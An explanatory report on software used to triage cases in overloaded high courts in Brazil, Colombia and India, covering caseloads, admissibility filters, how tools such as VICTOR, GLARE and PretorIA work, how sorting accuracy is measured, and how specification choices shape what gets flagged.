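# AI triage of cases in overloaded high courts: how legal tests are specified, and how sorting can drift unnoticed

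## Why high courts filter cases, and what triage decides

Triage in a high court is the sorting of incoming cases by subject, urgency or eligibility before a judge decides them. Clerks and registry staff have long done this sorting by hand. In supreme and constitutional courts that receive tens or hundreds of thousands of cases a year, triage determines what happens to most of them, because ten or thirty judges cannot study that many files. It includes applying a filter, which is a legal test a case must pass before the court will hear it, and routing, which assigns the case to a track: a full hearing, return to a lower court, suspension, or a place in the queue.

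Several of these courts now use software for some of this work. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF) uses VICTOR to match appeals to legal questions the court has already numbered, and Colombia's Constitutional Court uses PretorIA to label rulings on fundamental rights. In India, a Supreme Court committee released draft regulations for AI in courts in June 2026. What such software can get right or wrong depends on the filters it helps apply and on the caseloads that led courts to adopt those filters.

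### The caseloads

In Brazil, the STF rules on the constitution, and the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) has the last word on federal statutes. The STJ carries far more cases. Its 33 justices received a record 508,666 in 2025, roughly 15,400 each, according to the STJ's *Relatório do Presidente* (2026), and the court issued 781,783 decisions that year. It had 318,651 cases pending on 31 December, about 4% fewer than a year earlier. The STJ's *Relatório de Gestão do Exercício de 2025* (2026) lists the emergency measures behind this output, including some 300 judges on temporary loan who worked remotely for the justices' offices. But intake has kept rising. Oliveira, Souza and Pimenta (2026), in *Panorama Tribunais Superiores*, report 260,220 new cases for the first half of 2026, nearly 25,000 more than in the same months of 2025.

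Herman Benjamin, the STJ's president until August 2026, argued in the president's report that no respected democracy has anything similar. France's two equivalent courts, with about 200 members each, decide 10,000 to 20,000 cases on average, and Benjamin put the output of India's 34 Supreme Court judges at about a thousand decisions. The Indian number probably covers only full written judgments, so the comparison overstates the gap. At that pace, the court would need some nine decades to clear its backlog. Benjamin is more persuasive when he says that the STJ has become a third instance open to everyone, reviewing any decision of 27 state courts and six federal regional courts. Many of its cases are disputes about access. Oliveira, Souza and Pimenta (2026), in *Panorama STJ*, count 316,153 cases in 2025, over 60% of the total, in which a litigant challenged a lower court's refusal to let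 an appeal through.

The STF works on a smaller scale. Its statistical bulletin for the first half of 2025, *Prestação Jurisdicional*, records 41,084 new cases and 18,760 pending on 30 June, the smallest backlog in 33 years. Only 6.2% of appeals succeeded. *STF tem 47 julgamentos parados após um ano com vaga aberta* (Fontes, October 2026) reports that Luís Roberto Barroso's seat had been empty for a year, that 47 judgments had stalled, and that nine of the ten remaining justices each had 546 more cases as a result.

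Many of the STF's cases repeat one another because, under Brazil's civil-law tradition, Supreme Court decisions did not generally bind lower courts, so the same questions kept coming back. A 2004 constitutional reform introduced instruments borrowed from common-law countries to stop this, including binding precedents, which are short statements of law that lower courts and public bodies must follow. In *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court*, Tinarrage, Ennes and colleagues (2025) traced five of the most cited binding precedents through STF decisions up to 2018. They expected citations to peak and then fall as the law settled, but citations of all five kept growing. At least for these five precedents, giving lower courts a binding answer had not been enough to keep similar cases from reaching the STF.

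In Colombia the volume comes from the tutela, an action that anyone can bring before an ordinary judge to protect a fundamental right. Derechos Digitales' *Colombia* (2021), a study of PretorIA by two researchers at the Colombian centre Dejusticia, reports that the Constitutional Court received an average of about 12,000 tutela files a week in 2019. That makes about 624,000 a year, which fits the figure of more than 600,000 in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Colombia* (2026), part of an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice. The Oxford survey also states that PretorIA processes about 4,500 cases a day, but over 250 working days that would come to more than 1.1 million, nearly twice the court's intake. The survey gives no basis for the daily figure, which may describe the software's capacity or count documents instead of cases, so the annual total is a safer measure of how many people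 turn to the court.

India's Supreme Court had more than 93,000 matters pending in March 2026, according to an article by the law firm S.S. Rana & Co. for the legal directory Chambers. This figure counts pending cases, so it can be compared with the 318,651 at the STJ and the 18,760 at the STF, but not with Colombia's yearly inflow.

### Brazil's general repercussion test

The 2004 reform also gave the STF a filter. A litigant who wants the court to hear a constitutional appeal must show "general repercussion", meaning that the question matters economically, politically, socially or legally beyond the interests of the parties.

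An appeal goes through several stages before any justice considers that test. The court that gave the judgment looks at the appeal first and may refuse to send it on. The litigant can contest the refusal, and most appeals reach the STF this way. Of the 25,892 appeals that the STF received in the first half of 2025, 21,123 challenged such a refusal. Only 2.6% of those succeeded, compared with 23.6% of the appeals that the lower court had let through. At the STF, most appeals go first to the office of the court's president, which received an average of 1,982 a month in that half-year, while each of the other justices received 58. An appeal that has a formal defect or repeats a settled question can end there.

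If an appeal raises a question that the court has not yet dealt with, the justices vote on it. Refusing a question takes two thirds of the justices, so the rule favours admission. TRF2, a federal appeals court, describes a recent example in its bulletin on precedents. The lead appeal concerned the date from which the Selic, Brazil's benchmark interest rate, applies to debts that a court has ordered someone to pay. The justices held unanimously that the question was constitutional and then that it had general repercussion. It became Theme 1457, a numbered legal question whose answer governs all similar appeals.

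Once a theme exists, lower courts hold back appeals that raise the same question, and the justice in charge can halt every case on it nationwide. When the STF decides the lead appeal, the lower courts apply its answer to the cases they have held. In the first half of 2025 the justices voted on 44 new themes, recognising general repercussion in 31 and denying it in 13. They also decided 26 existing themes on the merits, which released 82,797 suspended cases, an average of more than 3,000 per theme. Another 137 themes were still pending. The number of cases on hold varies widely between themes. In the state of Santa Catarina, TJSC's *Quantitativo de Sobrestados (por Tema)* (2026) lists 34 under a theme about public servants' unused leave and one under a theme about unions for small craft businesses.

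The STJ uses a similar device for federal statutes. In June 2026, for example, it opened Theme 1444, on whether a court can issue a payment order against the state, with withdrawals blocked, before enforcement proceedings are final (STJ, 2026). Brazil's Congress has since given the STJ its own relevance filter, modelled on general repercussion.

Under this design, a clerk or a program must match appeals to a known list of themes and also notice when an appeal raises a question missing from the list. The second task is harder because no category exists yet for that question.

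### Selection in Colombia and listing in India

Colombia's Constitutional Court does not require litigants to meet a comparable test. A judge rules on the tutela, the losing side can appeal once, and the file then goes automatically to the Constitutional Court for "eventual review". Court staff go through the incoming rulings, using PretorIA as a search aid, and propose candidates. Judges of the court sitting as a selection chamber then choose which rulings to review. Under Decree 2591 of 1991, which governs the tutela, they have discretion over this choice and need not give reasons. A panel issues new judgments on the selected rulings, and these judgments build the court's case law on fundamental rights. The other rulings stand, although another judge of the court or the national ombudsman can ask for a second look. The litigant has no right to one.

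The Blavatnik School says that selection is still manual and that each case is reviewed individually. At 2,400 files per working day, most of these reviews must be very brief, so the search and labelling stage has more influence than its modest description suggests.

India's Supreme Court sorts cases mainly by when it hears them. Most litigants reach it by asking for special leave to appeal, which the constitution allows from almost any court or tribunal. The court's registry checks each petition for defects, such as missing documents or late filing, which the lawyer must fix. The registry then assigns the petition a subject category, and the Chief Justice, as "master of the roster", decides which judges hear which categories. Next the petition needs a place on a cause list, the published list of matters that a bench will hear on a given day. Lawyers can ask for an urgent listing. At a short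 first hearing, the judges either dismiss the petition or let it join the queue for a full hearing. S.S. Rana & Co. name the automatic preparation of cause lists and the scrutiny of defects among the tasks where AI could help reduce the backlog. Together, these two seemingly clerical tasks determine whether and when a judge sees a case.

### Four things triage can do to a case

Triage can label a case, rank it, route it, or screen it for defects. An error costs the litigant something different each time.

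A label is the category that a person or a model attaches to a case, such as a subject, a right or a theme number. A label can do harm only when someone acts on it. An appeal with the wrong theme number may wait years for a ruling on a different legal question, and then have that ruling applied to it even though it does not fit. In Colombia, staff search the rulings by word and category, so a missing label can keep a ruling out of the results.

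Ranking puts cases in order, so those ranked low wait longer. A favourable judgment can then come too late to help a person in detention or a patient who needs a treatment. Where judges choose freely from a huge pool, a low rank can also amount to a refusal, because nobody reads that far down the list.

Routing sends a case along a track, and the harm is easiest to see when that track is suspension. In April 2025 the STF justice Gilmar Mendes halted all Brazilian cases on "pejotização", the practice of hiring workers as if they were companies, until the court decides the issue. The court held a public hearing on it that October (Correio Braziliense, 2025). Jornal de Brasília's *Ministros do STF sugerem priorizar julgamento de casos com repercussão geral* (2026) reports that in August 2026 justices proposed giving priority to cases with general repercussion, because judgment can take years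 and the long suspensions create uncertainty. A month later, a dispute among the justices was also holding up the pejotização cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Crise no STF impacta julgamento de ações de pejotização, uberização e reforma* (2026). By then, a worker with a suspended claim for unpaid benefits had waited 17 months, though no judge had found fault with the claim. Routes inside a court are less visible. At the STJ, 41% of cases in 2025 up to 29 September went to the court's presidency after triage by staff, and 58% went to individual justices (STJ, 2025).

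Screening for defects catches late filings, missing papers and appeals that do not address the reasons for the judgment they challenge. The STJ has a unit that keeps plainly inadmissible appeals from reaching the justices' offices. A screening mistake can end a sound claim for reasons unrelated to its substance, and litigants without an experienced lawyer are the least likely to spot the mistake in time.

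A judge who decides the merits rules on who is right, for instance whether a company owed its driver holiday pay, while triage settles whether, when and before whom the court will take up that question. In practice, triage can also affect the outcome. A refusal to hear an appeal leaves the lower judgment in force, and once a theme has an answer, deciding that a case belongs to the theme largely decides the case. The STF's statistics do not separate the two clearly, because they count the main decision in a case as a "final decision" even if the justice never examined the merits. The court issued about 42,000 of these in the first half of 2025, and single justices made 80% of its decisions of all kinds. These figures do not show how many litigants got an answer to their claim.

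### How to measure a sorting model

Most of the programs that do this work are classifiers, models that assign a document to one of a fixed set of categories. They are trained on labels, the categories that people or some existing record have attached to past documents. Tinarrage and colleagues, for example, trained several models on 29,743 STF decisions that cite a binding precedent, using the cited precedent as the label. They then ran the models on 634,068 decisions to find others on the same subjects.

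Most classifiers score each category and attach its label if the score is above a cutoff, called the threshold. A large language model instead learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it, and a court can ask it in ordinary words to pick the right category, with few labelled examples or none.

Judging the results takes care because the cases that matter most are rare. Suppose a court receives 10,000 appeals, and 200 of them raise a new legal question. A model flags 200 appeals as raising one and is right about 120 of them.

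| | New question | No new question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,720 | 9,800 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged appeals that deserve the flag, here 120 of 200, or 60%. Recall is the share of deserving appeals that get the flag, also 120 of 200, or 60%. Accuracy is the share of all appeals that the model sorts correctly, here 9,840 of 10,000, or 98.4%. A model that flagged nothing would still have an accuracy of 98%, since it would sort the 9,800 ordinary appeals correctly and miss only the 200 deserving ones.

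Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If the court lowers it so that the model flags 600 appeals, 180 of them correctly, recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 30%. The model now misses 20 new questions instead of 80, but its accuracy drops to 95.6%, lower than if it flagged nothing. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the court uses the flags. If staff read every flagged file, the 420 false alarms add some hours of work, but if a flag moves a case to a different track without review, each false alarm puts a litigant's case on the wrong track.

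Recall is also harder to measure than precision. A reviewer can check precision by reading the 200 flagged appeals, but checking recall means looking for the 80 missed ones among the 9,800 the model did not flag. A random sample of 500 of those would turn up about four. Tinarrage and colleagues had this problem with their larger collection. Only 4.7% of it was labelled, so they could compute the usual scores only on that part, and for the rest they had to read decisions by hand.

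## How the sorting systems work

A sorting program needs readable text, a list of categories and someone who acts on the labels. The systems in Brazil, Colombia and India meet these needs in different ways, and they differ in how much work a person still does between labelling and routing a case.

### VICTOR and the STF's themes

The STF started the VICTOR project at the end of 2017 and signed a research agreement with the University of Brasília the next year. Lawyers, software engineers and computer scientists at the university built the system with help from court staff. The agreement gave the system the fairly narrow task of helping staff identify the most common general repercussion themes in incoming appeals. Coelho's master's dissertation, *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal* (2025), traces this history and reproduces the court's written answers,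 dated 11 June 2025, to eleven questions.

Suppose a retired public servant loses a claim to be paid for unused leave and appeals to the STF on constitutional grounds. Brazilian courts use several electronic filing systems, so the case may arrive as a long run of scanned pages without clear breaks between the judgment, the appeal and the supporting papers. VICTOR first converts the page images into text and finds where each document begins and ends. It then labels the documents it uses: the trial judgment, the appeal court's ruling, procedural orders, the constitutional appeal and any appeal against the lower court's refusal to forward it. A classifier then suggests a theme based on the text of these documents.

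Errors can carry over from one step to the next. If the scan is poor, or the software mistakes the other side's reply for the appeal, the classifier works from the wrong text and may suggest a theme that the appeal never raised.

The university's law team prepared the training data from real case files. The developers began with the themes that had reached the STF most often in the two years before VICTOR, because training a classifier requires many past examples of each category.

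According to the STF's answers, the software's suggestion appears as soon as the appeal is in STF Digital, the court's electronic case system, and an analyst then checks whether the appeal fits the suggested theme. If it does, the case normally goes back to the lower court under that theme. The public servant's claim could therefore end with an analyst confirming the software's match, and the STF might never examine the particular facts.

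Some descriptions overstate what VICTOR does. IRCAI's *Victor*, an entry in a UNESCO-backed directory of AI projects, states that the system identifies whether appeals meet the general repercussion requirement. The entry also says that the system suggests themes and officials validate them, and only this second description agrees with the STF's answers. The justices themselves apply the general repercussion test, and VICTOR matches appeals to questions on which they have already voted. The entry gives a processing time of about five seconds, which excludes the time an analyst needs to check the result.

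According to one of the STF's answers, VICTOR automatically switches off themes that seldom arrive and stops suggesting them. Coelho objects that the public cannot know which themes these are, and fears that appeals on them could escape proper scrutiny. The answers do not show that this happens, since an analyst can still assign such a theme by hand. But the analyst has to do it without the software's help, and a missing suggestion becomes harder to interpret. The appeal may belong to a theme that has been switched off, raise a new question, or belong to a common theme that the classifier missed.

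Since 2023 the STF has also had VitórIA, a separate tool that groups cases with similar texts. Unlike VICTOR, it can help with new questions, because it may group similar appeals before anyone has assigned a number to the question they share, though someone still has to look at the group and recognise that question.

Coelho dates VICTOR's introduction to 2018, the same year as the research agreement, so the first version was probably limited. By June 2025 the STF described the system as fully deployed. The university no longer worked on it, and the departments that used it could ask for new functions. Staff with legal training checked its output, which the court put at around 90% correct for the most frequent themes. The court stores VICTOR's suggestions and can open the code for an audit if its senior administration orders one. It does not regularly publish performance reports, arguing that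 VICTOR only makes suggestions and analysts supervise every assignment.

### Matching appeals to themes at the STJ

Special appeals, which concern federal statutes, go to the STJ, but much of the matching happens before they get there. Suppose a court declares an old tax debt time-barred, and the tax authority appeals, arguing that nobody notified it when the court suspended collection. It files the appeal with the court that gave the judgment, such as TRF2. Legal analysts there prepare the decision on whether the appeal is admissible, and the vice-president makes it.

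The analyst has to check the appeal against the STJ's list of repetitive themes, its counterpart to the STF's numbered questions. Gregório, Castro and colleagues (2024) describe three possible next steps in *GLARE*. The court can refer the appeal to the STJ as a case for its repetitive-appeals procedure, suspend it until the STJ answers the question, or return it to the original court so that an existing answer applies. They found that an average of 113 days passed at TRF2 between the vice-president's admission of an appeal and a decision on it.

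Matching an appeal to a theme is difficult partly because appeals are so much longer. In a collection of 7,967 special appeals and 190 themes, the median appeal had 3,980 words and the median theme 36. The longest appeal had nearly 68,000 words, and the shortest theme had six. An appeal recounts the dispute, the earlier rulings and several lines of argument, while a theme states a single legal question, usually in one paragraph.

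Themes can also be very close to one another. Themes 568 and 569 both concern the time limit for collecting tax debts and cite the same article of law. Theme 568 covers which events stop the time limit from running, while Theme 569 covers whether a court can declare the debt time-barred if the tax authority received no notice of the suspension. The appeal in the example belongs under 569, but most of its vocabulary fits either theme.

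GLARE is a research method for matching an appeal to the right theme. It first summarizes the appeal using a modified version of an older algorithm called LexRank, then compares the summary with the themes. LexRank links sentences that resemble each other and builds the summary from those with the most links. This can leave out the sentence that matters most, since a lawyer may repeat the history of the case on every page but state the legal question only once.

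GLARE therefore adds a second measure, which is how closely a sentence matches its nearest theme:

combined score = α × centrality + β × best match with any theme

The weights α and β set how much each measure counts. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and both measures run from 0 to 1. A sentence about the history of the case, with a centrality of 0.8 and a theme match of 0.1, scores 0.45. A sentence about the missing notice, with a centrality of 0.3 and a theme match of 0.9, scores 0.60 and ranks higher. In the best-performing setup, the 15 highest-scoring sentences formed the summary. The method copies them word for word because a program that writes its own summary may add things that the appeal does not contain.

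GLARE then uses the summary as a search query against the text of every theme. BM25, a formula from ordinary search engines, scores each theme by the words it shares with the summary, giving rare words more weight and correcting for the length of the text. The word "notice" would help more than "tax" to distinguish Theme 569 from Theme 568. The analyst receives six themes in order of similarity and chooses one or none. A short list suits the task because word matching can fail to capture fine differences between themes.

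Gregório and colleagues also tried embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings as well as words. BM25 worked better in their tests, perhaps because appeals and themes share so much technical vocabulary. But because BM25 matches words, it may rank an appeal with unusual wording low under its proper theme.

The researchers avoided supervised training because it needs labelled appeals. The STJ keeps adding themes, and a new theme has no labelled appeals, so an ordinary classifier cannot suggest it. TRF2's existing search tool has a similar limitation, since it suggests the themes of earlier appeals that resemble the new one. GLARE compares the appeal with the wording of each theme, so it can suggest a new theme on the day the STJ publishes it.

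For themes with plenty of examples, the supervised models did better than GLARE, which put the right theme among its six suggestions for about three quarters of appeals. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches.

GLARE is less suited to an appeal that raises a question no theme covers. Every appeal in the test collection had a theme, so the experiments do not show whether low similarity scores would reveal a new question. The summary step may also leave out such a question, because it favours sentences that resemble existing themes. An analyst who relies on the 15-sentence summary may therefore miss the new argument unless they go back to the full appeal.

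GLARE is separate from the STJ's own software. *Arquiteturas algorítmicas no Poder Judiciário* (Carvalho, Caetano and Espindola, 2025) names three tools at the court: Athos, Sócrates and Logos. Athos compares case texts to find similar cases, Sócrates extracts details such as the statutes an appeal invokes, and Logos uses a language model.

The STJ's minutes suggest that its automatic theme matching is still unfinished. In December 2025, the court's AI unit described the limits of the current grouping tool and outlined a new model for more precise triage, and the committee decided to keep studying sorting by theme (STJ, *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética*, 2025). In May 2026, members were still discussing the need to automate grouping and to stop identical cases from being scattered across the court, and they agreed to hold a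 separate meeting on it (STJ, minutes of the same committee, 2026). According to the abstract of *A inteligência artificial e critérios para o controle jurisdicional*, both the STF and the STJ already use AI in deciding whether appeals are admissible. For theme matching at the STJ, the minutes support the weaker claim that the court has a grouping tool whose limits its AI unit acknowledges.

Another STJ project deals with admissibility more directly. According to the law firm BMA, which draws on the court's technology plan for 2023 and 2024, the software is meant to read a lower court's refusal to admit an appeal, predict the grounds for that refusal, and check whether the litigant's new appeal rebuts them. Staff must make this comparison in the largest group of STJ cases. If the software misses a rebuttal and nobody notices, an admissible appeal can look defective. An ordinance of January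 2025 named the officials responsible for the project (STJ, 2025), which shows that it was under way but not that judges' offices were using it.

### PretorIA and the selection of tutelas

PretorIA processes rulings that judges have already given. For example, if a patient asks a court to order a health insurer to supply a medicine and loses, the file goes to the Constitutional Court, whose secretariat numbers it and decides when it will enter the selection process. *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases* (Saavedra and Upegui, 2021), the Dejusticia study that is the source of the weekly caseload figure above, describes what the software did from there as of December 2020.

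One module retrieves the ruling and another extracts its text. Some rulings arrive electronically, while paper ones need scanning and character recognition first. A loading module registers the document and passes it to the classifier, which checks the text for each of the court's categories. The results go into a database, and a sixth module connects the other five.

Court staff defined the categories, and the team wrote explicit rules for finding each one instead of training the classifier on examples. The rules used keywords, sentence structures and the relations between them. A rule for refused medicines, for instance, might require a term for a medicine near a verb of refusal and exclude rulings that mention medicine only in passing. Staff can read a rule and see why a ruling received a label, but writing rules is slow, and each rule finds only the wordings its writers anticipated.

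To check the rules, the team labelled about 2,500 rulings by hand and compared PretorIA's labels with their own. They expected to repeat this with new rulings for as long as they used the technique, and to refine or drop categories that worked badly. The first categories concerned the right to health.

The labels let staff open a sheet that lists the categories present in a ruling, search by any combination of words and categories, or look at statistics across many rulings. The sheet lists only categories, so anyone who wants to know why the judge refused the medicine has to read the ruling.

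People did the rest of the selection work. Law students on placement summarized the facts, the earlier decisions and the legal issues. A unit with one member from each of the nine justices' offices supervised them and proposed cases to the selection chamber, which consists of two justices drawn by lot each month. Those two could also pick cases themselves. The patient could ask the chamber to consider the file even if PretorIA had missed the relevant category. A patient without a lawyer may not know this, or may miss the deadline.

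PretorIA is often confused with its predecessor Prometea, which the public prosecutor's office of Buenos Aires has used since 2017. Prometea compares a new case with earlier ones, predicts the solution and can draft an opinion for a prosecutor to sign. Its developers at the University of Buenos Aires ran a trial at the Colombian court between November 2018 and January 2019. They reported that the software had analysed 2,016 rulings in two minutes and suggested the 32 most urgent cases. Publicity for the trial made it seem that the court already had a working system.

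The same laboratory then built PretorIA for the court, without Prometea's prediction function. According to Saavedra and Upegui, PretorIA does not draft opinions or propose a shortlist. A mistake about the patient's case would therefore be a wrong or missing label rather than a low rank.

The court's full chamber approved PretorIA's implementation in July 2020, with deployment planned for 2021. The Blavatnik School's 2026 survey describes the system as processing cases while people still select them, so it did enter service. The account of hand-written rules predates the launch, and the modular design allows the court to add or replace parts, so PretorIA's current method may be different.

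### MARIA and Logos

The newest tools in the Brazilian courts write text. The STF launched MARIA in December 2024. Correio da Manhã (2024) reported that its first functions were to draft headnotes from justices' votes and to summarise appeals. A headnote is the short statement of the ruling that appears at its top, and the appeal summaries go into the report that sets out a case before the decision. The court built MARIA into STF-Digital, where people can review and edit the drafts.

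A report can influence the choice of theme and route, even though these functions make neither choice. If the summary of the public servant's appeal leaves out an argument that distinguishes it from the theme, someone who works from the summary has less reason to question the match. Itabira Online reports that MARIA can also suggest responses to certain initial petitions, the documents that open a case. This third function comes closer to admissibility, because a response at that stage may concern whether the court can hear the case at all.

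At the STJ, Logos produces case reports and draft decisions, according to Bonin (2026) in *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial*. The November 2026 article announces training for the justices themselves. The STJ minutes from May had already recorded progress in training the justices' offices and plans to collect suggestions for improvement.

Logos is probably involved in admissibility decisions too, since many STJ cases challenge a refused appeal, and a draft decision in such a case has to address whether the refusal was right. If TRF2 had refused the tax authority's appeal and an office had used Logos on the challenge, the draft would have addressed whether the appeal should go further. The judge is responsible for the decision and can reject the draft. How often judges do so would be better evidence of Logos's influence than the formal rule that a human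 decides.

Public information on both courts' tools comes largely from the courts themselves. *Tecnologias Aplicadas à Gestão de Conflitos no Poder Judiciário* (2025), a survey by the Brazilian research foundation FGV, relied on information that the STF, the STJ and three other courts supplied. In minutes from December 2025, the STJ (2025) recorded that a committee had begun drafting internal rules on AI tools and members had proposed a web page on the subject.

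### Defect detection and docket priority in India

At India's Supreme Court, the sorting tool closest to regular use checks petitions for defects. The law ministry told parliament in March 2025 that the court had developed it with IIT Madras, an engineering institute, and linked it to the electronic filing software. The court had given a prototype to 200 advocates-on-record, the lawyers entitled to file cases there.

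A lawyer uploads a petition to such a tool, which flags possible defects, such as a missing document, so that the lawyer can correct them before the registry makes its own check. A false alarm wastes some of the lawyer's time, and a missed defect leaves the petition no worse off than it would be without the software. Errors would matter more if the registry accepted the software's list without checking it, because a petition with an uncorrected defect does not move towards a hearing. The court also uses AI to translate judgments and transcribe hearings, but neither task involves sorting cases.

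Docket prioritisation is at a much earlier stage. The draft regulations of June 2026 would permit courts to use AI for it, but this does not show that the Supreme Court lets software decide the order in which it hears cases.

### The systems side by side

| System | Function | Method | Status | Human step | Published documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICTOR (STF) | Suggests general repercussion themes | Text extraction, document recognition, trained classifier | Fully deployed as of June 2025 | Analyst checks each suggestion | Written answers in Coelho; no regular performance report |
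| Grouping tool (STJ) | Groups similar cases | Text comparison | In use; the court was planning a replacement in December 2025 | Staff and judges' offices use the groups | Brief STJ minutes |
| GLARE | Ranks six repetitive themes for an appeal | Extracted summary and BM25 search | Research method | Analyst picks one theme or none | Full method, code and data from Gregório and colleagues |
| Admissibility project (STJ) | Compares grounds of refusal with the new appeal | Prediction from text | Project under way in January 2025 | Judge decides on admissibility | STJ ordinance; summary by BMA |
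| PretorIA (Colombia) | Labels tutela rulings; search and statistics | Hand-written rules as of 2020 | In service, according to the Blavatnik School | Staff propose cases; two justices select | Detailed account before launch by Saavedra and Upegui |
| MARIA (STF) | Drafts headnotes and reports; suggests some responses to petitions | Language model | Launched December 2024 | Staff and justices review and edit | Press reports, including Correio da Manhã |
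| Logos (STJ) | Drafts reports and decisions | Language model | In use; training continued in 2026 | Judge reviews and decides | STJ minutes; press report by Bonin |
| Defect detection (India) | Flags filing defects | Machine learning | Prototype with 200 lawyers as of March 2025 | Lawyer corrects; registry checks | Law ministry's statement to parliament |
| Docket prioritisation (India) | Would help order cases for hearing | Not specified | Permitted only in the June 2026 draft | Chief Justice controls the roster | Draft regulations |

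## Specification: turning a disputed legal test into categories

Before any of these systems can sort a case, someone has to specify what it should look for. This specification includes the list of categories, the labels on past cases, the instructions and the thresholds. Developers usually test a model against labels that follow the same specification, so a good result shows that the model has learned the specification, but not whether the specification fits the law.

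Suppose a court wants software to flag appeals that raise important questions, and the developers define an important appeal as one with more than a certain sum at stake. The program reads the sum correctly in every file, so its precision and recall are both 100% under that definition. A tenant then appeals over a rule that affects a million leases, but the program doesn't flag the appeal because only three months' rent is at stake. The program applied the definition correctly, so a better model with the same definition would also miss the appeal.

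Few courts would accept such a crude definition as the whole test. Real specifications are harder to criticise because they result from several smaller choices that look technical.

### Choices that look technical

The list of categories comes first. At the STF it has a firm legal basis, because each theme is a question the justices have voted on. VICTOR's focus on frequent themes is a sensible way to save work, but it gives common questions more help than rare ones. A question can have general repercussion even if very few appeals raise it.

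PretorIA's categories describe topics, such as aspects of the right to health, while the Colombian court's guidance on selection uses different criteria. According to Saavedra and Upegui, these include objective criteria, such as a novel subject or a possible breach of the court's precedents, and subjective ones, such as the urgency of protecting a right. Supplementary criteria include the fight against corruption and serious harm to public assets, and the justices may add others. Staff can search for rulings on refused medicines and judge for themselves which are urgent. If the court had wanted an "urgent" category, the developers would have had to decide which features of a text indicate urgency, and their definition would have applied to every tutela ruling in the country.

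Someone then has to label past cases. Two lawyers can read the same appeal and disagree about its theme, and whoever settles the disagreement sets the standard that the model learns. If one office does all the labelling, the model learns that office's reading of the law. Having two people label the same cases independently shows how much room for disagreement there is. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects their agreement for chance:

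κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts each mark 10% of appeals as important and agree on 90% of all appeals. If they marked appeals at random at that rate, they would still agree on 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In 1,000 appeals, each analyst would mark 100 as important, but only 50 would be marked by both. If a model were trained on one analyst's labels, the other analyst would disagree with about half of the appeals it flagged.

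The developers must also choose which decision to use as the training label. An analyst may assign an appeal to a theme, a justice may confirm the assignment, and the lower court may later find that the case differs from the theme. Each decision leaves a record that could serve as the label. The analyst's assignment is the easiest to collect, but using it would count uncontested mistakes as correct. Using the lower court's finding would catch some of these mistakes, but it arrives much later and would make the lower court the final judge of what an STF theme covers.

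Some cases fit no category. A classifier that must always pick a theme from its list cannot flag a new question. If the list includes "other", the court has to decide how to handle the appeals that receive that label. It can send them to its most experienced staff as possible new questions on which the justices may need to vote, or it can treat them as leftovers and leave them until last.

Setting the threshold involves a view about which mistake is worse. Suppose a model gives the probability p that an appeal raises a new question, and the court considers a missed question k times as bad as a false alarm. It should flag the appeal if

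p × k > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1 / (1 + k)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the court should flag every appeal with a probability above 10%. A cutoff of 50%, a common default, gives both mistakes equal weight. Brazil's two-thirds rule for refusing general repercussion treats wrongly refusing a question as the worse mistake, since it lets a question in when the justices are divided. A court that flags new questions only when the software is fairly sure of them is treating false alarms as worse than misses.

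When a language model sorts the cases, much of the specification is in the wording of its instruction. *One Law, Many Languages* (2023), a set of legal tests for language models, includes a task in which the model labels Swiss judgments from "critical-1" to "critical-4". The model has to rate how likely the decision is to "get cited", with a higher number meaning a more likely citation. The instruction does not mention the number of people affected, urgency or the state of the law. A judgment that frees someone from unlawful detention by applying a settled rule should therefore get a low number, although it should get a high one if the model were instead told to rate how serious the consequences were for the person involved.

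### Three proxies for importance

Case files do not record how important a case is, so developers need a measurable proxy for the legal test. The obvious candidates are the label a clerk gave the case, whether the court selected it, and how often it was later cited.

Having a clerk label each case comes closest to applying the legal test directly. Stern, Kawamura and colleagues (2024), in *From Citations to Criticality*, describe an earlier data set built on importance scores from the European Court of Human Rights, which run from 1 for a key case to 4 for an unimportant one. They object that such labels take a lot of expert work and depend on the judgement of whoever assigns them. Time is also short in an overloaded court, and a clerk who has a few minutes per file will tend to notice the kinds of importance visible on the first pages. A model trained on those labels will learn to detect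 the same kinds.

The court's past selections carry more authority, since the judges made them. In Colombia they come with a short explanation, because the order listing the selected rulings has to mention the criteria used. In one entry from August 2020, the stated reason is disregard of the court's precedent. But the hundreds of thousands of rulings that the court did not select have no such explanation. Some were unimportant. Others raised a good question in a month when the chamber had already chosen enough cases, or never reached the two justices because staff had not proposed them. A model trained on selections would treat all of these as examples of unimportant cases. Another pair of justices could also lawfully have chosen differently.

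With citations, nobody has to label cases. Later judges cite decisions they find useful, and a program can count the citations. But the count comes years too late for the case itself, and it exists only for cases the court decided. An appeal turned away at triage cannot become a precedent, so citations cannot show whether the court turned away something important.

### Predicting which Swiss cases will matter

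Stern and colleagues applied the second and third of these proxies to 138,531 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from 2002 to 2023, in German, French and Italian. They wanted to know whether a model could predict which cases would be critical, meaning influential on later law, so that courts could hear those cases sooner or give them to more experienced judges.

The simpler label marks a case as critical if the court published it as a leading decision, and as non-critical otherwise. In one version of the task, 2,542 of the 74,799 training cases (3.4%) were critical. The Swiss court picks its leading decisions after it has decided them, so the label shows which cases the judges thought worth publishing, and these may not be the ones they would have thought worth hearing.

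The other label ranks the leading decisions by citations, with more weight for recent ones:

score = citations × (year − 2002 + 1) / (2023 − 2002 + 1)

A leading decision from 2002 with 100 citations scores 100 × 1/22, or about 4.5. One from 2020 with 10 citations scores 10 × 19/22, or about 8.6, so it ranks higher with a tenth of the citations. The researchers split the scores at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles to get four levels. The weighting stops old decisions from dominating because they have had more time to collect citations. But Swiss law doesn't fix how fast a precedent should lose weight, and a formula that discounted older decisions less would put many decisions on a different level. The ranking excludes ordinary judgments, even those that later courts cite often, because the court never published them as leading decisions.

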